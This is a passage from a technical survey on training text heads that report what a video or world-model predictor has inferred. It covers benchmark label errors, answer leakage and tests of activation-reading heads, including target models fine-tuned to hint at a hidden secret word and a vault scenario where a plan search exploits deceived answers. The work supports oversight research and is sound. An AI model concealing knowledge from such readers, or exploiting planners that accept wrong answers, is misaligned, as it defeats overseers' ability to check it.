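This has happened in VSI-Bench, a widely used benchmark. *OVO-S-Bench* (2026) describes it as about 5,000 questions on 288 indoor walkthroughs, with most of the questions generated from the metadata of 3D scans. The metadata cover the whole walkthrough, but models often receive only a sample of its frames. *ReVSI* (2026) found that many questions then become unanswerable or have the wrong answer. In one setting, 535 of 565 counting questions were still answerable, but the stored answer was correct for only 432. If the scan contains five chairs and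 the frames show four, training on the label "five" teaches a model to report a chair for which it has no evidence. *How Far are VLMs from Visual Spatial Intelligence?* (2025) had the same problem when a test reduced five-minute videos to 30 frames, and limited its own selection to videos of at most a minute. A question generator for a text head must also account for which frames the predictor receives.

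Asking only about visible facts would prevent this, but it would also exclude the facts that a viewer misses and the predictor can infer, which are what make true-state labels valuable. To find them, the trainer can change a hidden fact in the simulator, leave everything else alone, and regenerate all of the predictor's inputs. If every pixel, sensor reading and command is the same, no head can determine the answer, and the label should be "cannot be determined" or a probability. If the videos look alike to people but some other input differs, such as the commands to the vault's actuators, the question is worth keeping. The difference shows that the inputs contain evidence, but the predictor may have failed to use it.

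Scenes that mislead the viewer also have to be common, since the translator has little advantage when they are rare. Generators built to test vision tend to exclude them. CLEVR requires every object to be partly visible, and FlowBench requires the moved object to stay in the camera's view. But FlowBench's method of planning rare outcomes would also work for producing misleading scenes. A program could plan a swap, run it, render the vault with and without the swap, and keep the pairs in which the videos match but the records differ.

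Quality checks could remove these misleading scenes. Liu and colleagues use a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, to screen their simulated training data for plausibility and correctness. Xiong and colleagues recommend checking that events are visually clear and having people review ambiguous cases. A reviewer who sees a diamond on its pedestal next to the label "absent" might discard the example as a mistake, so checks on misleading scenes have to compare the label with the simulator's record.

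### Answers that leak from the question

Template questions often reveal their answers because their generator keeps producing the same regularities. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, measured this on VSI-Bench. They trained a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on 10,000 questions that used the benchmark's templates but were about other scenes. They then tested it with and without the video, on the full benchmark and on a version with the most predictable questions removed.

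| Test set | Training | Score with video | Score without video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | before | 36.7 | 25.9 |
| Original | after | 57.1 | 44.7 |
| Debiased | before | 31.3 | 20.3 |
| Debiased | after | 48.7 | 32.0 |

Without video, the trained model scored 44.7 on the original benchmark, more than the untrained model scored with video. Training raised the score without video by 18.8 points and the score with video by 20.4, so most of the apparent progress was possible without the video. More than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". Dishwashers are all about the same size, so a model can estimate their size from the word alone. In another benchmark, CV-Bench, books were the nearer of two objects in 60 of 64 questions.

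The debiased set is less than half the size of the original, and it only reduces the problem. SIMS-V, the collection of simulated rooms described earlier, was designed as training data for VSI-Bench. Brown and colleagues report that training on it improved two models on the debiased questions by 7.7% and 5.4%, and conclude that the models learned to reason about what they see. That conclusion calls for some caution, because the table shows that template training raised LLaVA-Video's score on the debiased set by 11.7 points even without the video.

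If a text head can get an answer from the question's wording, training does less to make it use the predictor's signal. In the formula for the translator's lead, I(Y; S | O), the question's text is part of the observations O, so any clue in the wording that overlaps with the predictor's signal reduces the lead. For example, if the generator asks whether the diamond is still on its pedestal only when the thief's script has run, the head can learn to infer from the question alone that the script has run. The generator can remove this clue by asking the same question about both scenes in a matched pair, one with a swap and one without.

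Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Game Generation to Game Playing*, use a similar control when they generate training games for AI agents. They create pairs of tasks with the same scene but different instructions, such as shooting all the red objects or all the blue ones. They discard a game if a player who goes for the wrong target often succeeds. Their checks also catch games that an agent can win by pressing random keys. A text head instead needs pairs in which the question stays the same and the hidden state changes.

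Balancing the answers across a dataset helps, but the answers to questions with a particular wording can still be skewed. CLEVR's questions about whether an object exists have equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, yet a network that read only the question got 60% right. Johnson and colleagues suspect that questions with longer descriptions more often have the answer "no", since a scene is less likely to contain a large red cube than a red cube of any size. The same network got 42% of counting questions right.

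The proportions of answers can also create a shortcut. For questions about whether an object touches a wall, the FlowBench planner targets only 8% "no" answers. If the test has the same proportion, a model that always answers "yes" would score 92%, and the three models trained on FlowBench scored between 93.0% and 94.7%. In four other categories, the planner's target is for the move to change the answer about 80% of the time, so that a model can't read the answer from the first picture. But when the question is yes or no, a model could read that answer and reverse it. After training, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 76.3% when it had to imagine the outcome and 73.9% when it could see it. The FlowBench paper attributes this difference to biases in training.

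Balancing also changes how often each answer occurs compared with the real world, so the head's odds need the adjustment described earlier.

### Letting a language model write

Templates produce stilted questions, and a language model can make them more varied. In FlowBench, the model may reword the question and the choices, but code determines the answer. A careless rewording can still make the label wrong. Suppose the plant covers 40% of the phone, and the stored answer to "Does the plant block the phone?" is "yes". If the model rewords this as "Is the phone hidden?", most people would answer "no", but the stored answer would still be "yes".

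One safeguard is to translate the new wording back into a program and check that the program gives the same answer. Yi and colleagues trained a network to turn CLEVRER's questions into programs, and its performance levelled off at about 1,000 examples. Freely worded questions would probably need more.

Explanations carry a greater risk. For each simulated FlowBench question, a vision-language model wrote an explanation from the simulator's measurements and the picture after the move. It then wrote a second explanation from the picture before the move, using the first as a guide. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 57.4% on simulated scenes after training on the second explanations, compared with 76.3% after training on answers alone. On real pictures, the version trained on explanations scored 47.8%, slightly below the 49.8% the model scored without this training when prompted to reason step by step.

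The comparison doesn't show why the explanations were worse, and long texts may be harder to learn from. But the explanations also bring back some of the problems of human description. The final answer is a true-state label, while the sentences before it are a language model's account of how someone might have reached that answer from the picture. When a swap leaves the video unchanged, nothing in the picture can truthfully explain the answer, so the language model would have to invent a visible clue or cite a record that the text head never receives. The explanation can also dominate training, because if every word counts equally in the loss, a hundred words of explanation have a hundred times the weight of a one-word answer. A safer explanation would list the intermediate results of the question's program, as in the table for the brown cube, because the generator can compute each of them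 from the record.

### Definitions inside the generator

Even a generator that uses no language model depends on human judgments about words. Johnson and colleagues found it hard to match the ordinary use of "behind", which varies with viewpoint and context, so they chose a simple definition. Let d be the direction in which the camera points, projected onto the ground, and let a and b be the ground positions of two objects. The first object is behind the second if

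d · (a − b) > 0,

that is, if it lies further along the camera's direction. An object at the far left of the picture is therefore "behind" one at the far right if it is slightly further away, although few people would describe it like that.

FlowBench counts an object as touching a wall if the gap is less than 22 cm. One of the planner's standard moves stops about 10 cm short of the wall, so the head learns to answer "yes" despite a visible gap. "Closest" also has two meanings in the dataset. The program measures from center to center to find the three objects closest to the one that moved, but it uses the gap between outer edges, where it can, to find which of four landmarks is closest. A long sofa could therefore be the closest landmark without being among the three closest objects.

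All the questions on real images measure distances between surfaces. After training on the simulated questions, all three models became worse at counting nearby objects in real images. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, fell from 38.2% to 29.5%. The change of definition may have contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the same change applied to questions about whether a single object was near, and the models improved on those.

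Unlike the errors of human describers, these judgments are written in code that others can inspect. The author sets the 22 cm limit once, and the program applies it without using the video, so a convincing fake can't influence the result. If users mean something stricter by "touching", the author can change the limit and recompute all the labels. Putting the measure in the question also helps. Some FlowBench categories do this, for example with questions about how many objects are within half a meter.

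For the vault, the most important term to define is "the diamond". A CLEVR-style record describes objects by shape, size, color and material. If the program looks for a diamond-shaped object on the pedestal, it will find the fake and return "present", so the supposed ground truth will be the same wrong answer a deceived viewer would give. CLEVRER avoids this ambiguity by never putting two identical objects in the same scene, but that also rules out a perfect replica. A generator for scenes with swaps has to give every object a permanent identity and make "the diamond" refer to the original stone wherever it goes.

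## Connecting the text head to the predictor

Once the questions and true-state labels are ready, the trainer has to decide what the text head reads, how large it is, and whether its training is allowed to change the predictor. A head can score well either by reading what the predictor has computed or by answering without it, and these decisions affect which is easier.

### A head that describes imagined plans

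*Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language* (Barker and Leonetti, 2026) describes Somniloquy, a system that attaches a text head to a predictor, the world model DreamerV3. A world model learns from an agent's experience how the agent's surroundings respond to its actions, so the agent can try out actions inside the model before taking them.

Dreamer describes each moment with a latent state, a list of numbers in two parts. The first part, h, is a running memory of earlier steps. The second, z, adds information from the current observation. A network learns to predict z from h alone, so the model can also run without observations. From a starting state, the model picks an action, computes the next h, predicts the next z, and repeats. This produces an imagined plan, a sequence of actions and predicted latent states.

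The text head is a small encoder-decoder transformer. A linear layer converts each of Dreamer's latent states into a vector, the encoder processes the sequence of vectors, and the decoder writes a description one word at a time. The target descriptions for training come from a narrator, a program with hand-written rules for each environment. It reads the simulator's record of a sequence of steps and describes what the agent did and what happened. Only the narrator uses this record. Dreamer receives the agent's observations and actions, and the text head receives Dreamer's latent states.

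Somniloquy trains the two together by minimizing

L = β_pred L_pred + β_dyn L_dyn + β_rep L_rep + 10 L_trans.

The first three terms come from Dreamer. L_pred penalizes errors in reconstructing observations and in predicting rewards and episode ends, while L_dyn and L_rep bring the estimate of z made without the observation closer to the one made with it. L_trans is the log loss on the narrator's words, summed over the description. Barker and Leonetti chose the weight of 10 because it made the translation loss about as large as the reconstruction loss, and they leave other weights to future work.

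The latent states used in training come from recorded experience, which favors direct translation. Each z already reflects the observation at that step, so the head can describe the step from z alone and gains little by learning how the world changes. When it later translates an imagined plan, the states contain Dreamer's forecasts, and the head has had little practice at forecasting. However, the head might still use earlier states to infer facts that no frame shows, such as the contents of a closed drawer.

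### Checking a translation against what happens

Latent states have no reference translations, so Barker and Leonetti compared each translation with the outcome. The agent imagines a 16-step plan, and the head translates it. The agent then carries out the plan in the simulator, and the narrator describes the result. They compared the two descriptions using BLEU-4, a standard machine translation score from 0 to 1 that measures how many runs of one to four words two texts share.

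This test used two environments without randomness: Crafter, a simplified 2D version of Minecraft, and a kitchen in AI2-THOR, a realistic 3D home simulator. In Crafter, the scores stayed high throughout training, even as the latent states and the agent's behavior kept changing. In AI2-THOR, they were also good, but lower and more variable.

The third environment, built in MiniGrid, contains teleporters that send the agent to a random location, so even a perfect forecast often differs from what happens next. The head translated 30 imagined plans from each starting state, and Barker and Leonetti compared the share of translations that named each destination with its true probability. They measured the gap with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. If two destinations are equally likely, and 60% of the translations name the first and 40% the second,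 the distance is 0.1. Barker and Leonetti describe the match as only somewhat accurate.

BLEU can give a high score to a description that gets the only interesting fact wrong. If the true description is "the robot grasps the cup by the handle" and the head writes "rim" instead of "handle", the score is still 0.84. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *From Foresight to Forethought*, found that ROUGE-L, another measure of shared wording, could not cleanly separate descriptions of the same grasp from descriptions of different ones. Barker and Leonetti tried several other translation metrics and got similar scores, but those metrics may have the same weakness. They also kept the Crafter map the same within each training run, so the head could have learned where the trees and water are instead of reading this from the latent state.

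They acknowledge a more basic limit. When a translation doesn't match the outcome, their test can't show whether Dreamer's forecast was wrong or the head misdescribed a correct one. A match is ambiguous too, because the head could have predicted the outcome from the first latent state alone.

A further experiment gives some evidence that both parts worked. In BabyAI, a set of simple grid worlds, Barker and Leonetti froze the model and trained new policies entirely in imagination. The policies received a reward only when the head's translation stated that the agent had reached a goal, such as a red key. After 100 updates, the policies for all four goals succeeded in every test in the actual environment. If the forecasts or translations had been badly wrong about these goals, the policies would have learned to reach the wrong places. But the agent trained in a single fixed environment, and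 the goals were visible objects.

### Letting the labels change the predictor

Barker and Leonetti also trained a version in which the translation loss did not update Dreamer, so the head was trained on latent states learned only from Dreamer's own losses. Translations were about as good in both versions. Agents in AI2-THOR earned higher and more consistent rewards when the translation loss also shaped the latent states, but there was no significant difference in Crafter.

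Blocking the translation loss therefore has little downside, at least in these environments, for someone who wants to know what the predictor learned from forecasting. It also prevents confusion between what the predictor learned from forecasting and what it learned from the labels. If the narrator reports swapped diamonds and the translation loss reaches the predictor, the predictor may develop a swap detector that its forecasts never needed. The head reads this detector accurately, but the detector came from the labels, so it can fail on a new kind of swap in the same way as a detector inside a self-reasoning head.

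On the other hand, shared training could ease Skade's worry that a large predictor's concepts may be too unlike ours to translate easily, because a translation loss pushes the predictor to keep its latent states easy to put into words. This helps only if the predictor also uses those easily translated features to make its forecasts. It might instead learn separate features for forecasting and for the narrator's vocabulary, and the score would be the same.

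Fine-tuning can also destroy what a predictor has learned. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) studied networks that forecast simulated fluids and orbits. With the weights frozen, linear probes recovered quantities such as internal energy and gravitational force, with correlations above 0.90 in some tests outside the training conditions. When the researchers repeated an earlier experiment that fine-tuned the orbit model, the correlation fell to about 0.05. The fine-tuned network had discarded quantities that change along the orbit, such as speed and distance, and relied on constants such as mass. Somniloquy is partly protected because Dreamer's forecasting losses still apply while the head trains.

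Internò and colleagues also found the opposite error. The predictors failed to learn one of the simulations, a supernova. A small nonlinear probe on the frozen network estimated the explosion's internal energy with an average error of 126%. Fine-tuning the last layer reduced the error to 65%, and fine-tuning the whole network reduced it to 18%, though with a wide margin. During fine-tuning, the network learned something from the labels that it had not learned from forecasting, so a user who saw only the 18% figure would wrongly conclude that the predictor had already understood supernovae.

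### A large language model reading a frozen predictor

Wu and colleagues, whose work Barker and Leonetti cite as concurrent with their own, froze the predictor and used a much larger head. The predictor is DreamerV3, which they first trained on recordings of a real robot arm, about 300 for each task. The head is Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, an 11-billion-parameter language model that normally accepts images. They replaced its image encoder with one linear layer that turns each latent state into an input token. They adapted the language model with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. In total, they updated about 0.27% as many parameters as the original model has.

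In use, the robot proposes six plans, and Dreamer forecasts latent states over 64 steps for each. The text head reads a quarter of these states and writes, for example, that the robot will grasp the cup by its handle. The same language model then compares the six descriptions and chooses the plan that best suits the task.

People wrote the training descriptions from the recordings, so these labels carry the usual risks of human description. The describers also saw what actually happened, while the head received Dreamer's forecast from the first moment and the planned actions. Training therefore rewards the head for correcting Dreamer's habitual errors. Simulator labels would have the same effect here. Training the head on latent states that include the observations, as Somniloquy does, avoids much of this problem.

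Wu and colleagues compared their head with several alternatives on two tasks, picking up a cup and picking up a bag of chips. A person judged whether each description matched what the robot did.

| Model that writes the description | What it receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama | Dreamer's forecast latent states | 0.82 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | latent states computed from the real future | 0.85 |
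| Fine-tuned Llama with its image encoder | current images, and the planned actions as text | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o without fine-tuning | images decoded from Dreamer's forecast | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o without fine-tuning | images of the real future | 0.52 |

The third row is nearly an input-only baseline, and its low score suggests that the head in the first row depends on Dreamer's forecast. But the score could also be low for other reasons. A language model may be poor at using arm movements written out as numbers, and Wu and colleagues trained this baseline with compressed weights and a lower learning rate.

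In the second row, replacing the forecast with the real future raised accuracy by only three points, so most of the mistakes would have occurred even with a perfect forecast. They came from the way Dreamer encodes a scene or the way the head describes it. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, attribute their system's failures mainly to imprecise forecasts, although they report similar accuracy for the world model (78%) and the descriptions (80%).

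Dreamer can decode its latent states into pictures, so when a description is wrong, a person can check whether the picture is wrong too. The same check would help with Somniloquy, but only for visible facts.

A head with prior knowledge can also handle changes in instructions that a small one can't. Wu and colleagues trained a classifier to read the same latent states and predict whether a plan would succeed. On the original cup task, robots succeeded 80% of the time with either the classifier or the descriptions. They then changed the instructions to mention oil on the cup's handle, so the robot had to hold the rim. The success rate stayed at 80% with the descriptions but fell to zero with the classifier, which had learned only what counted as success under the old instructions. The language model could apply what it already knew about oily handles because it had a description of the grasp.

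The same knowledge makes it less certain that the model is translating the latent states directly. A model trained on a lot of text about robots and cups can write a plausible account from a few clues, and it may fill in what usually happens where the latent states are unclear. Somniloquy's transformer has orders of magnitude fewer parameters and a vocabulary limited to the narrator's words. It has less general knowledge to fill gaps with, but it also can't answer freely worded questions.

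### Whether the head also sees the frames

Neither of these heads receives the raw frames. Adding them might improve accuracy, since a latent state can omit small details, but it would also let the head easily answer most training questions, such as whether a cup is on a table, from the frames alone. In the vault, a head with both the camera feed and the predictor would need the predictor only for scenes where the picture is misleading.

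Withholding the frames from the text head doesn't remove their information from the latent states. Dreamer's reconstruction loss forces these states to contain enough detail to redraw the frame, so a capable head could recover the scene and reason about it as a viewer would. Restricting the head to latent states that the predictor imagines after the last observation is more effective. No frames exist for those moments, so the head has to use the predictor's forecast or make its own from what the states retain of the starting scene.

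Reading decoded frames instead of latent states loses anything the predictor represents but the picture doesn't show. Even visible facts may be harder to recover. GPT-4o did poorly on Dreamer's decoded images, although it had no training for the task. Ghorbani cites work by Guo and colleagues in which probes on a video generator's internal features outperformed an existing evaluator that looked at the decoded video.

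### A single model trained on questions about the future

*Semantic World Models* (Berg, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses no separate predictor. It adds a linear layer to PaliGemma, a vision-language model with three billion parameters, so that the model can take robot actions as input. The model receives one picture, a list of planned actions and a question such as "Is the red star touching the blue cube?", and it answers for the moment after the last action. The correct answers for training come from the simulator's record of that moment, up to 20 steps ahead. Training adjusts all of the model's weights to make those answers more likely.

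The model was accurate in both simulated environments that Berg and colleagues used. In LangTable, where a robot pushes colored blocks around a table, it answered 92.9% of questions correctly in familiar scenes and 88.3% in scenes with new combinations of color and shape. In OGBench, where an arm stacks cubes, accuracy was 96.9% in familiar scenes and 88.2% when the background color changed. The error rate in OGBench rose from about 3% to 12%, although the new background did not affect the physics. Training on a mixture of skilled and unskilled behavior worked better than training on skilled behavior alone.

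Such a model may be all that a robot needs. When Berg and colleagues adjusted the robot's actions to make the desired answers more likely, its average success rate rose from 14% to 82% in LangTable and from 45% to 76% in OGBench. But the model has no separate predictor for a text head to read, and so no separate signal S in the earlier formula for a translator's lead over a viewer-only head. PaliGemma had learned from pictures and text, and its further training consisted only of labelled questions, so anything it learned there about how blocks move came from learning to match those labels.

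This matters most for facts that the labels don't cover. A head that reads a separate predictor might draw on what the predictor learned from unlabelled footage. A Semantic World Model has to answer new kinds of questions using PaliGemma's earlier training or similarities to the labelled questions. The whole model is in effect a self-reasoning head. When it helps to choose actions, it also resembles the vault's search procedure, because the search favors any plan for which the model gives the desired answer, even when that answer is wrong.

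Simulator records are hard to obtain for real scenes, so Berg and colleagues tested whether Google's Gemini Embodied Reasoning model could write the answers instead. The model answered each question several times from the images, and the most common answer became the label. These labels agreed with the simulator's record for 90% of the questions in LangTable and 92% in OGBench. Agreement in OGBench ranged from 100% on whether the robot had grasped a cube to 75% on whether two blocks had moved closer together. On DROID, a collection of real robot recordings, the labels agreed with hand-written answers 87% of the time, though the hand-written answers could also contain mistakes.

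An error rate of about 10% may be tolerable for visible facts. But Gemini gets the same kind of images a person would see, so a convincing fake could mislead both.

### Physical state inside video models

Simulator records also supply exact targets for probes, which helps measure how much information a video predictor contains for a text head to translate. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) reports a simple case in which linear probes on frozen V-JEPA 2 features located an object in a rendered robot scene with an error of 9.8 mm, compared with 84 mm for a linear probe on raw pixels, even though V-JEPA 2 had learned from real internet video.

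In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) looked for quantities that no single frame shows. They used the Genesis simulator to make 200 videos each of a rolling ball, colliding balls and a ball in flight under varying gravity. They added noise to the videos and passed them through three frozen video generators, which normally produce video by removing noise step by step. They then fitted linear probes to estimate the simulator's values from the generators' internal activity. For comparison, they fitted the same kind of probe to each generator's input, a compressed and noisy version of the video together with a clean first frame.

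The table gives R² for two of the quantities at a middle level of noise. An R² of 1 means perfect estimates, and 0 means estimates no better than always guessing the average.

| Quantity | Generator | Activity around the ball | Input around the ball | Activity averaged over the whole frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of rolling ball | Wan 2.1 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Speed of rolling ball | CogVideoX-1.5 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
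| Speed of rolling ball | Open-Sora 2.0 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Gravity | Wan 2.1 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Gravity | CogVideoX-1.5 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Gravity | Open-Sora 2.0 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.17 |

A linear probe could read most of the information about speed directly from the input, but not the strength of gravity, so the networks had evidently computed something that made gravity easier to read. Other evidence suggested that the generators use some of this information. Kneifl and colleagues shifted a generator's internal activity along the probe's direction for "rolling right" while it was generating a video of a ball that would otherwise have rolled left. This made some balls roll right in all three generators, and it worked more often than requesting that direction in a written prompt. A shift toward "rolling left" reversed none of the balls.

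These results are limited to scenes with a few rigid balls and no clutter. Kneifl and colleagues also recorded the networks' activity on noisy versions of finished videos, so the networks had some evidence about every frame and did not have to forecast from the first one alone. A probe can recover only what the video determines, so they made each ball's mass depend on its visible size because nothing else in the video would have revealed it.

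*RigidBench* (2026) reports weaker results for the same Wan model. Its probes read a separate state for each object at each moment. Among the continuous quantities, they recovered only position well, with weak results for velocity, orientation and the direction of contact between objects. The papers used different scenes and selected the internal activity differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. When training a text head, it would be unwise to assume that a predictor represents an object's velocity just because its videos look smooth.

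The last column of the table matters for the design of the head because averaging over the whole frame nearly erased the information about gravity, which was concentrated in the 1–2% of the network's tokens that covered the ball. A head that receives one averaged vector per video could therefore miss a fact that the predictor represents clearly. Kneifl and colleagues found the right tokens by using the ball's true position, which is privileged state and would not be available in real footage. A head could instead receive all the tokens and learn to select the relevant ones with attention, the mechanism by which a transformer weighs different parts of its input.

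The connection can lose information too. Kneifl and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Ballout and colleagues could read physical plausibility from the vision encoders of multimodal language models, but not after the projection into the language model. The depth at which the head attaches also matters. Kneifl and colleagues report that *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) found that speed and acceleration become linearly readable about a third of the way through V-JEPA and a similar video encoder.

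### How powerful the head should be

Some facts are present in a form that a linear probe cannot read. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) compared three kinds of probe on frozen V-JEPA models using MVP, a test of physical understanding. Linear probes scored between 43% and 48%, small neural networks between 72% and 88%, and probes that use attention to compare moments in time above 93%. On another test, IntPhys2, the gains from more powerful probes were smaller and less consistent. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a small world model for a block-pushing task, where the advantage of its training method over an earlier one was clearer with nonlinear probes than with linear ones.

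A text head limited to linear readouts would therefore miss much of what these models contain. But a probe that compares moments in time can also do some of the physics itself. If the features only tracked objects' positions, the probe could learn to compute velocities from them and detect impossible movements. The 93% score therefore doesn't show whether the predictor represents the violation or the probe infers it from good measurements. A language model with billions of parameters has far more capacity for this kind of inference than a probe.

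Internò and colleagues therefore prefer simple probes for finding out what a predictor has learned. A text head can't be that simple, because it has to interpret questions and write answers. A reasonable compromise is to keep the predictor frozen, put a small adapter between it and the language model, and increase the adapter's capacity only when the head misses facts that stronger probes can recover. Even then, the trainer needs to compare the head with an input-only baseline of the same size, since a large language model can infer a good deal from whatever a small adapter passes to it.

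## Testing whether the head reads the predictor

High accuracy on held-out scenes doesn't show how a text head gets its answers. In the vault example, a self-reasoning head that had learned to spot suspicious commands scored exactly as well as a direct translator on the kinds of swap the simulator produces. To tell the two apart, an experimenter needs cases where the predictor's conclusion and the head's own inference lead to different answers. There are at least five ways to create such cases.

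| Test | What the experimenter does | Direct translator | Self-reasoning head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-only baseline | trains a similar model on the same questions, with raw observations in place of the predictor's state | beats the baseline where the predictor has inferred something the baseline can't | scores about the same as the baseline |
| Swapped activations | asks about one scene but supplies the state from another | answers for the scene the state came from | ignores the swap if it has another source, such as the frames; otherwise follows it too |
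| Planted false belief | retrains the predictor to expect something false and leaves the head alone | repeats the predictor's mistake | gives the correct answer |
| Direct edit | changes the part of the state that represents one inferred fact | changes its answer to match | keeps its answer |
| Held-back law | lets the predictor learn a law from footage but leaves it out of the head's questions | answers according to the law | answers as if the law didn't exist |

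Most of the evidence about these tests comes from language models. In those experiments, a target language model takes the predictor's place, and the head is a second language model that answers questions about it. The head reads the target's activations, which are the numbers the target computes at each layer for each piece of its input text.

### A baseline that sees only the input

Several of these heads follow a training method that Pan, Chen and Steinhardt described in *LatentQA* (2024). They gave Llama 3 an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, followed by an ordinary message. They recorded the activations at layer 15 and inserted them at the start of a copy of the model, together with a question such as "How will the assistant speak?" Then they trained the copy to answer correctly, using 16,732 examples written by another language model. The copy could take a shortcut by reading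 the instruction's words straight from the activations, so in some examples they supplied only the activations of the message, which still carry traces of the instruction.

In one test, the head had to give facts about something named in a text, such as the sport LeBron James plays. It beat linear probes by an average of 32.2 percentage points and earlier heads by 38.2. But every method in the comparison read activations, so the results don't show whether the activations were necessary.

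*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* added the missing baseline, an ordinary copy of the model that received the text but no activations. The head and the baseline answered questions from six categories, including countries' currencies and athletes' positions. With Llama 3, both averaged 0.64. With Ministral, a model of the same size, the head averaged 0.61 and the baseline 0.68.

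The head received no text, but it could have recovered the text from the activations. To test this, the researchers trained a model to reconstruct the input from Llama 3's layer-15 activations, and had an ordinary Llama 3 answer from the reconstruction. It got 82% of the currency questions right, compared with 78% for a head reading the same layer. On questions about athletes' sports, it got 76% right and the head got 83%. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls this kind of recovery text inversion and attributes many apparent successes of publicly released heads to it. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, training data designed to prevent text inversion only modestly reduced vagueness and made-up details in the answers.

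*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses inversion as a method. One model writes a text from an activation without seeing the question, and a separate model answers the question from that text alone. A person can inspect the text to see whether a mistake arose in reading the activation or in answering the question. However, the training rewards agreement with the original input, so it doesn't reward the text for including anything the target model computed beyond that input.

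A tie with the baseline means less than it seems to when the baseline is a copy of the target. Both models know that the currency of the United States is the dollar, so the baseline can repeat whatever the target would have worked out. There is a more general reason for caution. Once its weights are fixed, a predictor computes its state s from its full input x, so s = f(x), and for any fact Y

I(Y; s | x) = 0.

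In the vault example, the translator beat a head that had only what a viewer sees. A baseline that received all of x and could compute f would close that gap, so the test compares models of limited size and training. A language model trained on a few hundred thousand labelled scenes can't easily reproduce what a video predictor learned from a million hours of footage, so a tie would be more informative in that case. It would suggest that the head doesn't use the predictor's inferences, or that the predictor makes none that help with those questions.

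A head can also beat a baseline that uses the same model. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied a type of head that learns without labelled answers. One model describes an activation in words, a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description, and training rewards both when the reconstruction is accurate. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, a book's historical period or an essay writer's native language. With almost all of 32 ways of asking, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than when it read the text. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the text alone. The evidence was therefore in the text, but Qwen's activations held it in a form that was easier to use.

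The state may not contain the answers to some questions. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behavior in ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find its causes. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a short function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict from a transcript whether a given edit would change the behavior. None of three tools that read the target model's activations improved its predictions. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behavior, but almost never how they were related. One tool was a head of the kind Bazzani and Mossing studied, and its descriptions included a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior.

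A video predictor has a similar limit. To forecast where a cube will stop, it doesn't need to work out where the cube would have stopped without the sphere. A head that answers CLEVRER's questions about removed objects may have to work that out itself, however well it reads the state.

### Facts that only the target knows

An experimenter can remove the baseline's advantage by teaching the target something the head has never learned. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* does this with PersonaQA, a set of biographies and interviews about made-up people, each with a country of origin and a favorite food, drink, sport, board game and type of music. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 on these texts, then asked a head about the fine-tuned model's activations.

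The dataset has three versions. In one, the attributes fit stereotypes about the names, and the head named the right country 72% of the time. Another shuffles the attributes among the people, and accuracy fell to 3%. The third uses invented names and attributes, and the head scored 0.00 on all six attributes, although the target had learned them. When the head read the activations of a target trained on the shuffled version, it gave the original, stereotypical answers more often than the shuffled ones the target had learned, so it was mostly guessing from the names.

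In the reverse test, the researchers trained the head on the invented facts and left the target unchanged. A faithful translator would have scored zero, since the target had no information about these people. The head got between 12% and 45% of the answers right, depending on the attribute.

The head scored zero on invented attributes partly because it would have had to produce words it had never seen. When the researchers trained both models on an enlarged version with fewer possible answers and tested them on held-out people, the head scored 15% to 33%. A linear probe did about as well, scoring 18% to 38%, so the activations may have contained little that any reader could extract.

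Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, rebuilt the shuffled version of the dataset and obtained somewhat better results. They trained their heads on about a million examples, some of which involved predicting the words just before or after an activation. The target's prompt contained only a name, as in "My name is Maria Silva", and the head had to supply, say, a favorite food. Heads for three open models got about 14% right, compared with about 5% for untrained copies, and a head for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35%. The fine-tuned targets answered over 80% of such questions when asked directly, but they did little better than chance when the questions were yes-or-no. A fact stored in a model's weights doesn't always appear in its activations, and a prompt that gives only a name does little to make the model compute a favorite food.

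Another kind of planted knowledge is a secret word, such as "moon", that a target learns to hint at without ever using. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied heads trained on the original models to fine-tuned copies, without training the heads further. The heads' descriptions named the secret word at 14% to 27% of text positions. This is good evidence that the heads read the target, since the word appears nowhere in the input.

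Further training on the target can make a head worse. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, by Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), a head trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the secret word 94% of the time for one group of targets. Heads trained on the activations of a target with the same secret named it only 35% of the time, and heads trained on targets with other secrets named it 71% of the time. Linear probes could still find the word inside the heads that failed to name it. One likely reason for the failures is that the secret was present throughout training whatever the correct answer was, so the head learned to disregard it. So a wrong answer doesn't prove that the fact is missing from the state.

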